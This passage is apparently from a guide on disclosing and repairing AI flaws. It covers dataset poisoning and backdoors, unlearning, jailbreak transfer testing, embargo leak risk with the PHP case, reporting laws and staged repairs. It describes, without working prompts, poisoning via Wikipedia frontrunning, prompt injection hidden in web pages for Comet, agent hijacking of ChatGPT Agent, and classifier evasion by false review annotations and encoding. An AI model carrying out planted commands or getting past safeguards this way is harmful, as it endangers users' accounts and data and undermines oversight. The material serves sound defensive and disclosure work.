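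*Frontrunning* targets datasets made from periodic copies of a site such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the copying follows a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the edit stays in the dataset even after editors revert it on the site.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended publishing a hash of every image alongside its address, so that a downloader can reject any image that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets adopted such checks. The researchers also wrote a patch for the most popular downloading tool, because the hashes only help if the tool checks them. They also warned Wikipedia and proposed that dataset makers copy its pages in random order or wait for moderators to correct them.

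Exact hash checks wrongly reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and miss images that were already malicious when the maintainer indexed them. LAION computed hashes for its images in early 2023 because of this research. A year later, it put the same hashes to an unexpected use by comparing them with the lists of illegal images.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that percentages understate the danger. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger, which in this case made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack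 wasn't reliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is fairly harmless, and the study leaves open whether so few documents could plant a more dangerous one or affect much larger models. The team poisoned only its own training runs, so it had no dataset maintainer to warn. But the result means that a report of a few hundred suspicious documents deserves a maintainer's attention, even in a dataset of billions.

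Someone who finds poisoned data should save the example, its address, the time and, if possible, the original version, because the attacker can swap a harmless picture back in at any time and a Wikipedia editor may revert the page in good faith. They should report it to the dataset's maintainer and to developers known to have trained on the affected version. If they know the trigger, they should keep it in the restricted evidence until those developers have tested their models, because anyone who learns it can use the backdoor. Removing the examples repairs the dataset only for future users, so developers with trained models still have to test for the trigger.

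### Hazardous technical data

Even when the virology papers in a training set are lawful to possess and still available on publishers' websites, the finder can add to the danger by gathering them into one file or explaining which missing step each one supplies. A report should identify documents by their entry numbers or hashes and leave out the contents. If the flaw is that a model recites such a document, a short, harmless excerpt may be enough to prove the match.

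The developer's channel for weapons-related reports is the right place to report first, since its staff should already have rules for handling such material. A government tester such as AISI or CAISI could help if several developers used the same dataset. The dataset's maintainer needs to know which entries to remove, but doesn't need an expert's ranking of them by danger. As with LAION-5B, the maintainer can hide which entries are dangerous by removing a broader category, although here that also removes legitimate science.

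Hash lists are of limited use here because a paraphrase can contain the same instructions as the original. Filters have to classify text by subject, and a strict filter will also remove material that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

### Why deleting a file doesn't repair the model

Training changes the weights a little with each batch of examples. In its simplest form, one step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), x(t))

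where w(t) stands for the weights before the step, x(t) for the examples used, g for the direction in which the model's error on them grows fastest, and η for a small step size. After the step, the model no longer needs the examples, so deleting them from the disk leaves the weights exactly as they were. Undoing that one step later doesn't work either. Every subsequent step started from weights that the bad examples had already moved, so their influence is mixed in with everything the model learned afterwards.

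Dangerous data is easiest to deal with before training. LAION filtered its data, but mostly with keywords and automatic classifiers. Thiel argued that a child safety organisation could have helped it remove every known abuse image while it was building the dataset. Filtering also looks promising for hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering protects less well when a product can search the web. The models were also small by current standards.

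If the model already exists, a developer can try *unlearning*, which means adjusting the weights so that the model loses particular knowledge. This takes much less computation than full retraining, but it may only hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asking about others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the second set. Unlearning is a reasonable temporary measure for a developer that serves a model only through its own website, because it can prevent outsiders from retraining the model. With an open-weight model, anyone who has a copy can try to reverse the unlearning.

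Retraining from scratch without the bad data is the only one of these remedies that reliably removes its influence, but it's also the most expensive. A developer with saved copies of the weights can reduce the cost by restarting from the last copy made before training reached the bad data. Either way, retraining removes only what the developer has found, so the model will learn the same thing again from any duplicates left in the dataset.

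Removing the illegal images from its training data might not have stopped Stable Diffusion from generating sexual images of children. Thiel's report found that the abuse images probably influenced the model, but that it could also combine what it had learned separately about sexual activity and about children. Retraining on the main version of Re-LAION-5B would still expose the model to a good deal of adult sexual material. LAION's stricter version removes most of that material, cutting about 176 million entries instead of 65 million, so it deals better with this second cause.

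### Copies of datasets and models

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the data behind an open dataset such as LAION-5B. LAION could take down its index and ask users to delete their copies, but other copies were circulating publicly, and other organisations had downloaded the images. Full notification would have had to reach the sites hosting copies of the index, the laboratories storing the images, and everyone who had trained a model on them.

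A dataset can also contain other datasets. Dolma and RedPajama, two of the four datasets that Nasr and colleagues combined, each include a complete copy of an older dataset called C4. Someone who finds illegal or poisoned text in C4 has at least three maintainers to notify, plus the developers who used any of these datasets. A public record of each dataset's sources would make these people much easier to find.

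The list grows again once a model's weights are public. In late 2023, Thiel guessed that people had built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5. His report recommended that, where feasible, hosts stop distributing versions without added safety measures. Runway, which had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face the following year, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then many users had their own copies. In November 2024, a Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) still described models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities, where some offenders had trained them further on real abuse images.

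## Deciding who else is told

Everyone with a copy of a bad dataset or a flawed open-weight model needs to hear about the problem, and that may be thousands of people. It is harder to guess who needs to hear about a jailbreak of a hosted model, because it may concern only the company that runs the model or work equally well on competitors' models.

### Testing whether a flaw transfers

Some flaws pass from one model to another in ways that can be traced. Longpre and colleagues mention fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), dependence on another company's programming interface, and shared training data. A finder who knows a model's origins can often guess which other models have the same flaw.

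Jailbreaks can also transfer between models that have no parts in common. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed jailbreak text on open models and tested it on commercial ones. It worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. Developers have since replaced these models, but the gap shows why transfer has to be measured separately on each model.

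In a fair test, the tester sends the same requests to every model in fresh conversations. The tester first sends them without the jailbreak, because a model that answers them anyway has a different problem, and then adds the exact text that worked on the original model. If that fails, the tester should make a limited attempt to adapt the text, since an attacker would too, but the report should give the success rates for the exact and adapted text separately.

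If the jailbreak that worked in 14 of 20 conversations fails in all 20 on a second model, the second model may still be vulnerable. Even if the true success rate there were 10%, 20 failures in a row would happen about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The finder should therefore report "0 of 20", not "unaffected".

Testing a jailbreak on a competitor's chatbot also discloses it, because the prompt ends up in the competitor's logs. The finder may not have permission to attack that model either. It is safer to try open-weight models on a private machine first. If the jailbreak works on several of them, the finder can send the other developers a short warning that describes the type of flaw and asks whether they want to test it. The finder then sends the jailbreak text only to those that accept the embargo. Their engineers can test it without breaking any terms of service and can see which safeguards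 responded.

### Who can use a warning

It helps to ask what each possible recipient could do with the information before the repair. Other developers whose models have the flaw need the technique and a few examples so they can block it. Cloud companies that host the model may run an older version or their own filters, so they need the version number, the date of the update, and perhaps a temporary filtering rule.

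Businesses that build products on the model usually have to wait for its developer to fix a vulnerability. But a hospital that lets the model read patient records could switch that feature off for a week if it knew the feature was at risk, even without seeing the prompt that exploits it.

A government can protect likely victims or help test a repair, even though it can't repair the model itself. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) examines what each kind of recipient could do about a dangerous new AI ability. It suggests that governments could assess the effects and secure vulnerable parts of society, while companies that rent out computing power could keep records and help enforce restrictions. The paper covers abilities rather than flaws, but a jailbreak that unlocks such an ability calls for much the same help. Developers may hesitate to ask for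 this help because a government may act on a report before anyone has agreed how serious the flaw is, as Anthropic complained after the Fable 5 order.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Every extra recipient is also another person who might talk. Suppose that each of n recipients independently has the same probability p of leaking the flaw during the embargo. The probability that at least one of them leaks it is

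1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that all of them keep quiet. The table is an illustration with invented values of p, since nobody appears to have measured how often recipients leak AI flaws.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 15 recipients | 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% |

Making each recipient ten times less likely to leak lowers the risk about as much as cutting the list from 50 to 5. A coordinator who needs to tell 50 organisations can therefore keep the risk low by giving most of them very little worth leaking.

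The risk of a leak grows with time just as it does with the number of recipients. If p is each recipient's chance of leaking in one week, the exponent becomes n times the number of weeks. If fifty recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week, the chance that at least one of them leaks within ten weeks is about 39%.

Some recipients are more likely to leak than others. If four recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%, compared with 5% if all five were at 1%. Checking the least careful recipient may do more good than removing two careful ones.

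### How the PHP embargo failed

The formula assumes that recipients leak independently and that nobody outside the list knows about the vulnerability. An embargo on two flaws in ordinary software broke in October 2026, and the case shows how wrong these assumptions can be.

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. At the foundation's request, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on July 30, 2026. On August 11, Calif and OpenAI's researchers each found a way to exploit the weakness. Another company, Wiz, was making similar discoveries independently.

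About 15 people worked almost daily for several weeks to fix a PHP vulnerability. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* reports that the companies involved, which normally compete, had no contract and relied on trust. They also had to warn the distributors that package PHP for other people's systems, so that updates would be ready on release day.

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's account of what happened next. The release was due on October 22, but on the afternoon of October 20 (UTC) the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, without technical details. That evening the PHP project announced the coming fix and brought the release forward to 14:00 on October 21. About half an hour after the announcement, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Early the next morning Chainguard, which had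 received the patch in advance, released its own fixed packages more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

One of the first leaks came from someone who wasn't on the list. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* identifies the source as a self-employed consultant posting as "petecooper" on Hacker News, who had no connection to any of the organisations. A contact had told the consultant there was no embargo, and the contact had heard the same from someone else. When recipients forward a warning, the conditions attached to it can get lost, and n grows without the coordinator knowing, so the formula underestimates the risk.

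The leaks weren't independent either. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026) reports that the researcher Florian Roth posted more about the flaws "since the news is already out". If 50 recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking, always leaked together or not at all, the chance of any leak would be 1%, compared with 39% if they leaked independently. But each leak would be much worse, because the details would come out along with the news.

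Somebody outside the group may also have known already. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, three days before the leak, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them. If q is the probability that an outsider independently finds the flaw, the risk of early exposure becomes

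1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

With q at 30% and p at 1%, cutting the list from 50 to 5 lowers the total risk from about 58% to 33%. Shortening the list further can't bring the risk below 30%. Three teams using AI found these PHP flaws within weeks of each other, so q may well be high for flaws that AI tools can find.

Keeping the group small can also delay the repair, a risk that the formula leaves out. The weakness went unrepaired for two years while only a few maintainers knew about it. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that each proposed fix had drawbacks, and that the foundation blamed its security team's decision process and lack of resources for the delay. An outside engineer might have helped more in 2024 than the extra secrecy did.

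The early warning was still useful. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had protections running about nine hours before the release, including for non-paying customers. Attackers made millions of attempts after the announcement, but about three weeks later ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought people had exaggerated the danger, partly because the attack is hard to carry out on a live server. Defenders would not have that extra time with a leaked jailbreak if anyone could paste it into a chat window.

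Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames the race to be first with the news. Akamai, which sells web security, wants recipients to respect the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who may see a piece of information. Red limits it to named recipients, amber to the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need it, and green to the wider community, while clear lets anyone see it. The labels have no legal force, but they are easy to use. A coordinator can mark a jailbreak prompt red and write the embargo date on the first line of the file, so that anyone who receives the text also sees the conditions. This might have stopped petecooper's contact but not Chainguard, whose chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release as a deliberate decision made after talking to other researchers.

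### OpenAI's five stages

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes a general five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed after the PHP release for handling serious flaws in widely used software. The table shows what each stage involved for PHP and how it would apply to a flaw in a hosted model. OpenAI wrote the plan for software, so the last column is a suggested adaptation.

| Stage | What it meant for PHP | For a hosted model |
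|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix | Maintainers worked with Calif, Wiz and OpenAI | Carries over, but only the developer can change the model |
| Give some organisations a head start | Distributors prepared packages and security companies wrote filters | Applies to cloud hosts and other affected developers |
| Bring in governments | OpenAI and its partners contacted the White House, CISA and foreign partners | Applies if officials can protect likely victims or test the repair |
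| Widen the circle once the fix and dates are settled | More distributors, hosting companies and website operators prepared to update | Mostly unnecessary, since the developer can update the model for everyone |
| Publish the fix and keep helping | Users had to install a new version | Users install nothing, but businesses may need to retest their products |

The contrast with software is greatest in the last two rows. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. A company can change the model behind its chatbot without any action from its users, so it rarely has a reason to warn thousands of them in advance. Open-weight models are closer to PHP, because the people running them have to replace their own copies.

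OpenAI decides who gets early access based on whether the organisation has a protective role, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Organisations that qualify get only the details their job requires, such as signs of an attack to look for in their logs or a working exploit. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", so sharing less reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

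These tests also work well for jailbreaks. A competing developer whose model has the same flaw easily passes the first two, since it has users to protect and may need days to train a filter. A shop with a customer service chatbot has nothing to install and can wait. The test of handling sensitive information is the easiest to abuse, because large companies will usually look more secure than small ones that are just as exposed to the flaw. OpenAI says the same criteria should apply to comparable organisations. In a doubtful case, a small developer could get the description of the flaw immediately and the full prompt through a coordinator's secure system.

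PHP's maintainers had the final say over who received early access, but nobody has that role for a jailbreak that works on four companies' models. If the developer that receives the first report decides who else is told, it is deciding whether to tell its competitors. A neutral coordinator is the better choice, and the finder should ask for one before handing over the decision.

The plan also lists reasons to change the timetable, including a leak, an attack using the flaw, and stalled repairs that put users at greater risk. In an advance notice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, PHP likewise reserved the right to release the fix early if details came out or attacks began. Another of OpenAI's reasons is a public patch that reveals the flaw. A hosted model's patch isn't public in the same way, but attackers can notice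 when a chatbot suddenly starts refusing one odd kind of request, then try the same requests on competitors' models. Affected developers should therefore agree on a date to start blocking these requests when it is safe to wait, and warn the others when it isn't.

Some of the shared record-keeping for software vulnerabilities doesn't carry over to AI vulnerabilities. OpenAI's policy is generally to assign CVE numbers to issues in software it distributes, not to issues on its own servers, so a jailbreak of hosted ChatGPT would probably have no public identifier for recipients to track. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in other people's open-source and commercial software, and it isn't clear that a jailbreak of a competitor's chatbot counts. Officials at CISA and at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, want AI companies to play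 a larger role in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), but their concern is the large number of software bugs that AI is finding. For now, a coordinator handling a jailbreak can give it a private reference number that reveals nothing about the method.

### Ways to reach several organisations

FLARE-AI, from Longpre and colleagues, is the quickest way to reach many recipients, because one form can go to dozens of organisations. When the reporter names an affected model, the software suggests the relevant developers, coordinators and incident databases as recipients.

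It also makes it easy to tell too many people. A finder with a working jailbreak should remove the incident databases from the list until the repair is ready, and keep the full prompt out of the shared report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. But without a stored copy, FLARE-AI can't follow up with a developer that doesn't answer, or help four developers agree on a date.

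CERT/CC can do both. It runs an online platform called VINCE, where it can discuss a vulnerability privately with all the affected companies. It has decades of practice at this and doesn't sell a competing model. However, it can't force a developer to respond, and Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about such coordinators. CERT/CC is still the best existing choice for a finder whose jailbreak affects several developers.

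The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. In principle this is the fastest route between large developers, since they have already settled the terms. But a finder who isn't a member depends on the developer they report to to pass the report on, and developers outside the Forum may not hear about it. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement is working.

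Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and make their proposed independent grader a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identities it had verified. After grading a report, it would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers provide, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took.

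This would stop a competitor from deciding who hears what. The simultaneous notice also seems fair, although the leak calculation supports sending different recipients different amounts of detail. The riskiest part is a proposal to host shared sets of jailbreak data, which developers would use to train their safeguard classifiers. The data would be useful for repair, but a thief who copied it would have working attacks on every model not yet fixed. The clearinghouse could instead keep each developer's examples separate and delete the prompts once everyone had retrained. Another weakness is that it would publish embarrassing figures about the developers that fund it.

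O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a clearinghouse inside the US government two years earlier. It would have received evidence of dangerous AI abilities and passed the important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements. Unlike a voluntary body, a government one could compel developers to answer, but foreign developers and some independent finders might be reluctant to send it a working attack.

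The US government now has a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but its stated scope is software. According to Mondaq, Executive Order 14409 created it to handle the growing number of software vulnerabilities that AI discovers. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and participation is voluntary. It checks reports, removes duplicates, and sends the results to software companies and operators of critical infrastructure, using CERT/CC's VINCE platform for disclosure. A bug in the code that runs a chatbot could fit if an AI tool found it, but a jailbreak probably doesn't, because nobody can supply a software patch for it.

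Participants in Gold Eagle also need to check their legal position. Companies may rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for protection from lawsuits when they share information about threats. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and Mondaq advises companies unsure of their protection to look for it in the contract terms instead. The same uncertainty could discourage developers from sharing jailbreaks with each other.

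### What the law makes developers report

All of these routes are voluntary. Several laws require companies to report certain things to the authorities, but they mostly cover incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm or broken a rule, rather than flaws, which may never hurt anyone. A duty to report a stolen model, for example, doesn't require its developer to tell anyone about a jailbreak found in a private test.

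The table gives the main rules in the EU, California and New York. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Law or code | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Protection of secrets | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Since August 2025; the EU can enforce it since August 2026 |
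| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a signatory's model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | As under Article 55 | Yes, for companies that signed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk AI systems) | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Not yet in practice; high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
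| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National incident response team and ENISA | The company can mark details as sensitive, and the team can delay sharing them for security reasons | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026 |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | Officials owe professional secrecy | Since May 2018 |
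| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's trigger | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers can redact trade secrets from safety documents they publish | From January 1, 2027 |

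A universal jailbreak that a researcher tests in private probably triggers none of these duties, however dangerous it is. If an attacker used it to cripple a power grid, a developer that had signed the EU code would have two days to report the incident. If a prompt made a chatbot recite strangers' phone numbers, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline might apply, but lawyers could argue over whether repeating memorised data is a breach of security.

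The laws can also treat the same event differently. Under the EU code, the theft of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach that a signatory must report within five days. Under California's SB 53, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 also covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak that no one has used.

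The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of a flaw, because exploitation triggers it even if nobody has shown harm. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. But the act covers products such as apps and downloadable software, so a chatbot that is only a website may fall outside it unless it serves as the remote part of such a product. Under the act, exploiting a vulnerability involves a malicious actor using a system without its owner's permission, and it is unclear whether a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot fits that description.

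These duties apply to companies, not independent finders. But a finder's email can start a reporting deadline, because many deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of an incident. Both sides should record when the report arrived and whether it contained evidence of actual harm. California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so a finder whom a developer ignores can go to the state if the event meets the definition of such an incident.

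Reporting a flaw to an authority doesn't warn other developers whose systems share it, and FLARE-AI doesn't produce reports in the format any particular regulator requires, so a developer usually has to handle the legal report and the coordinated warnings separately. The developer should give the authority the facts the law requires and withhold the working prompt unless the authority needs it and can store it safely. The legal protections don't make a report entirely secret. California's office, for example, can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, though it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

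## Repairing the flaw in stages

If a model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can repair it, since warnings and legal reports don't change the model. The repair usually takes more than one step. A *mitigation timeline* is a dated series of these steps, from a temporary block to a tested, lasting repair. Without one, a developer can call a flaw "fixed" after blocking only the prompt in the report.

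| Stage | What goes in | What counts as done | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The finder's report | A named person is in charge and the finder has a reference number | The finder gets only an automated reply, or a refusal from someone who misread the report |
| Reproduce | The exact input, model version, settings and success rate | The developer gets the same result and records how often | Staff test a different version, or try once and give up |
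| Contain | The reproduced attack and its severity grade | The reported attack fails on every live route to the model | The block covers the website but not the programming interface |
| Repair | The cause, as far as anyone knows it, and many examples | The attack still fails after the developer removes the temporary block | The developer treats the temporary block as the repair |
| Test for variants | Fresh versions of the attack, plus harmless requests | Both error rates are below limits set beforehand | The developer retests only the original prompt |
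| Confirm with the finder | The date, version and a description of the repair | The finder has retested the live product and agrees, or both sides have recorded their disagreement | The finder can't tell which version is live |

The stages can overlap. If a flaw looks very dangerous, the developer can switch off the affected feature while engineers are still trying to reproduce the attack.

### A repair that failed after passing a test

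Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* gives an unusually complete timeline for a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. When asked to summarize a page, Comet gave the model the page's text without separating it from the user's instructions. An attacker could therefore hide commands in a web page, and the assistant might carry them out in the user's email or bank account.

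Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix two days later. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. A test on August 13 suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, so Brave published on August 20. Testing after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. In October, according to PPC Land, Brave found that commands could also reach the assistant through screenshots.

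As a competitor, Brave had a motive to keep looking for flaws, but its persistence helped Comet's users. The August 13 test could show only that the attacks Brave tried that day had failed. Perplexity's handling of another attack, CometJacking, reportedly failed at an earlier stage. PPC Land writes that the company saw "no security impact" in the reports and marked them "not applicable".

### Counting both kinds of error

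Suppose the developer of the coding tool in the earlier example wants to stop the jailbreak that worked in 14 of 20 conversations. The developer tests each of three possible repairs on the original prompt, 100 new variants and 10,000 harmless requests. The results in the table are invented.

| Possible repair | Original prompt blocked | New variants blocked | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks per million harmless requests |
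|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for the exact text | 20 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 1 of 10,000 | 100 |
| Block on any mention of exploits | 20 of 20 | 98 of 100 | 300 of 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Retrained classifier | 20 of 20 | 95 of 100 | 10 of 10,000 | 1,000 |

All three repairs appear to work perfectly if the developer retests only the original prompt, but the text filter misses 90 of the variants. The block on any mention of exploits catches three more variants than the classifier, but it also wrongly refuses 29,000 more of every million harmless requests. A developer that counted only harmful cases would overlook those refusals and choose the block. The classifier is the better long-term repair, although the cruder block might be acceptable for a few days if the jailbreak is very dangerous.

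The average can also hide a much higher error rate for one kind of request. If 1% of harmless requests are legitimate security work, a million harmless requests include 10,000 of them. If all 1,000 of the classifier's wrong blocks fall on security work, one in ten of those requests will be blocked. The developer therefore needs a separate set of harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as questions from people fixing their own code.

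The number of harmful attempts matters too. As in the tests for transfer, 20 failures in a row prove little. Even at a true success rate of 1%, there is only about a 5% chance that 300 attempts would all fail.

### Choosing a measure

The measures available for a hosted model differ greatly in how long they take and in what they break. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when the developer decides to act.

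| Measure | Speed | Coverage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting an interface or feature | Hours or days | Every attack that needs the feature, whatever its wording | Legitimate users lose the feature too |
| Updating a safeguard classifier | Days or weeks | The reported attack and some variants, on routes the classifier checks | Some harmless requests fail |
| Restricting users | Fast if the developer has already verified them, slow if not | Fewer people can try the attack, but the flaw remains | Some legitimate users lose access, and others must prove who they are |
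| Further training | Weeks | The model itself, including products with no classifier | Other behaviour can get worse |
| Retraining from scratch | Months | Flaws caused by the training data | The cost is very high, and the new model needs a full set of tests |
| Withdrawal | Minutes or hours | Every copy on the developer's servers | Everyone loses the service |

Limiting a feature can work even if the model remains easy to fool. Chaikin and Sahib suggest that a browser should always ask the user before it sends an email. A hidden command might still cause the model to write an email, but the attacker would also need the user's approval to send it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar control for models that operate a computer. The rules about when to ask for confirmation are in the system message, a set of standing instructions to the model, so OpenAI can change them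 quickly without retraining.

A classifier update may cover one trick or a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both. Government testers found that certain annotations, such as a false claim that a human had reviewed the text, could get past early classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges through encoding, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying class of vulnerability. The document doesn't include the time either repair took, so it's unclear whether the broader one took longer.

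An older case shows how a repair can recognise known attack prompts without fixing the general problem. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts that people shared online, found that about 71% of these prompts worked less than 10% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. That version refused even to work out 1 + 1 when the question came inside one of the blocked prompts. This side effect was small, because few people need to do arithmetic inside a jailbreak prompt. But three of the prompts still worked more than 80% of the time.

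Later updates can also undo repairs. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 and found that the November version resisted jailbreaks well but the later v0125 did worse. A developer should therefore save every reported jailbreak and retest it before each release, as software companies do with old bugs.

Restricting who has access makes sense when a safeguard blocks a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It reserves the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders. The tenfold figure doesn't measure how accurate the safeguards are. The new Fable 5 classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests.

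### How long repairs have taken

The fastest well-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and does tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in it. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless to attackers. Its team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted text takes control of what the agent does. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

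OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report. That speed is impressive, but it doesn't show that developers can fix every jailbreak in a day. This attack required ordinary software vulnerabilities as well as fooling the model, so fixing any step it depended on would stop it. OpenAI doesn't describe the fix or say whether CAISI retested it. The case also shows why a developer should be slow to reject a report as unexploitable, since CAISI's own experts at first wrongly thought the vulnerabilities couldn't be exploited.

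Other repairs to OpenAI's agents took days or weeks. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw called AgentForger on June 4, 2026. The flaw let an attacker run an invisible agent that followed instructions sent by email. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and fixed the flaw by June 8. A year earlier, the security company Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI confirmed the same day and patched within two weeks. Aurascape says its product let customers limit agent mode in the meantime, though it was also advertising that product.

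Work on safeguards against biological misuse took much longer. The UK's AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. It sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some problems by changing the product's code, others by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by training classifiers on the jailbreaks AISI had found. Some attacks had worked because harmful material could enter or leave the product without passing through any moderation system. A better classifier wouldn't have stopped those attacks, so developers should test repairs on the complete product.

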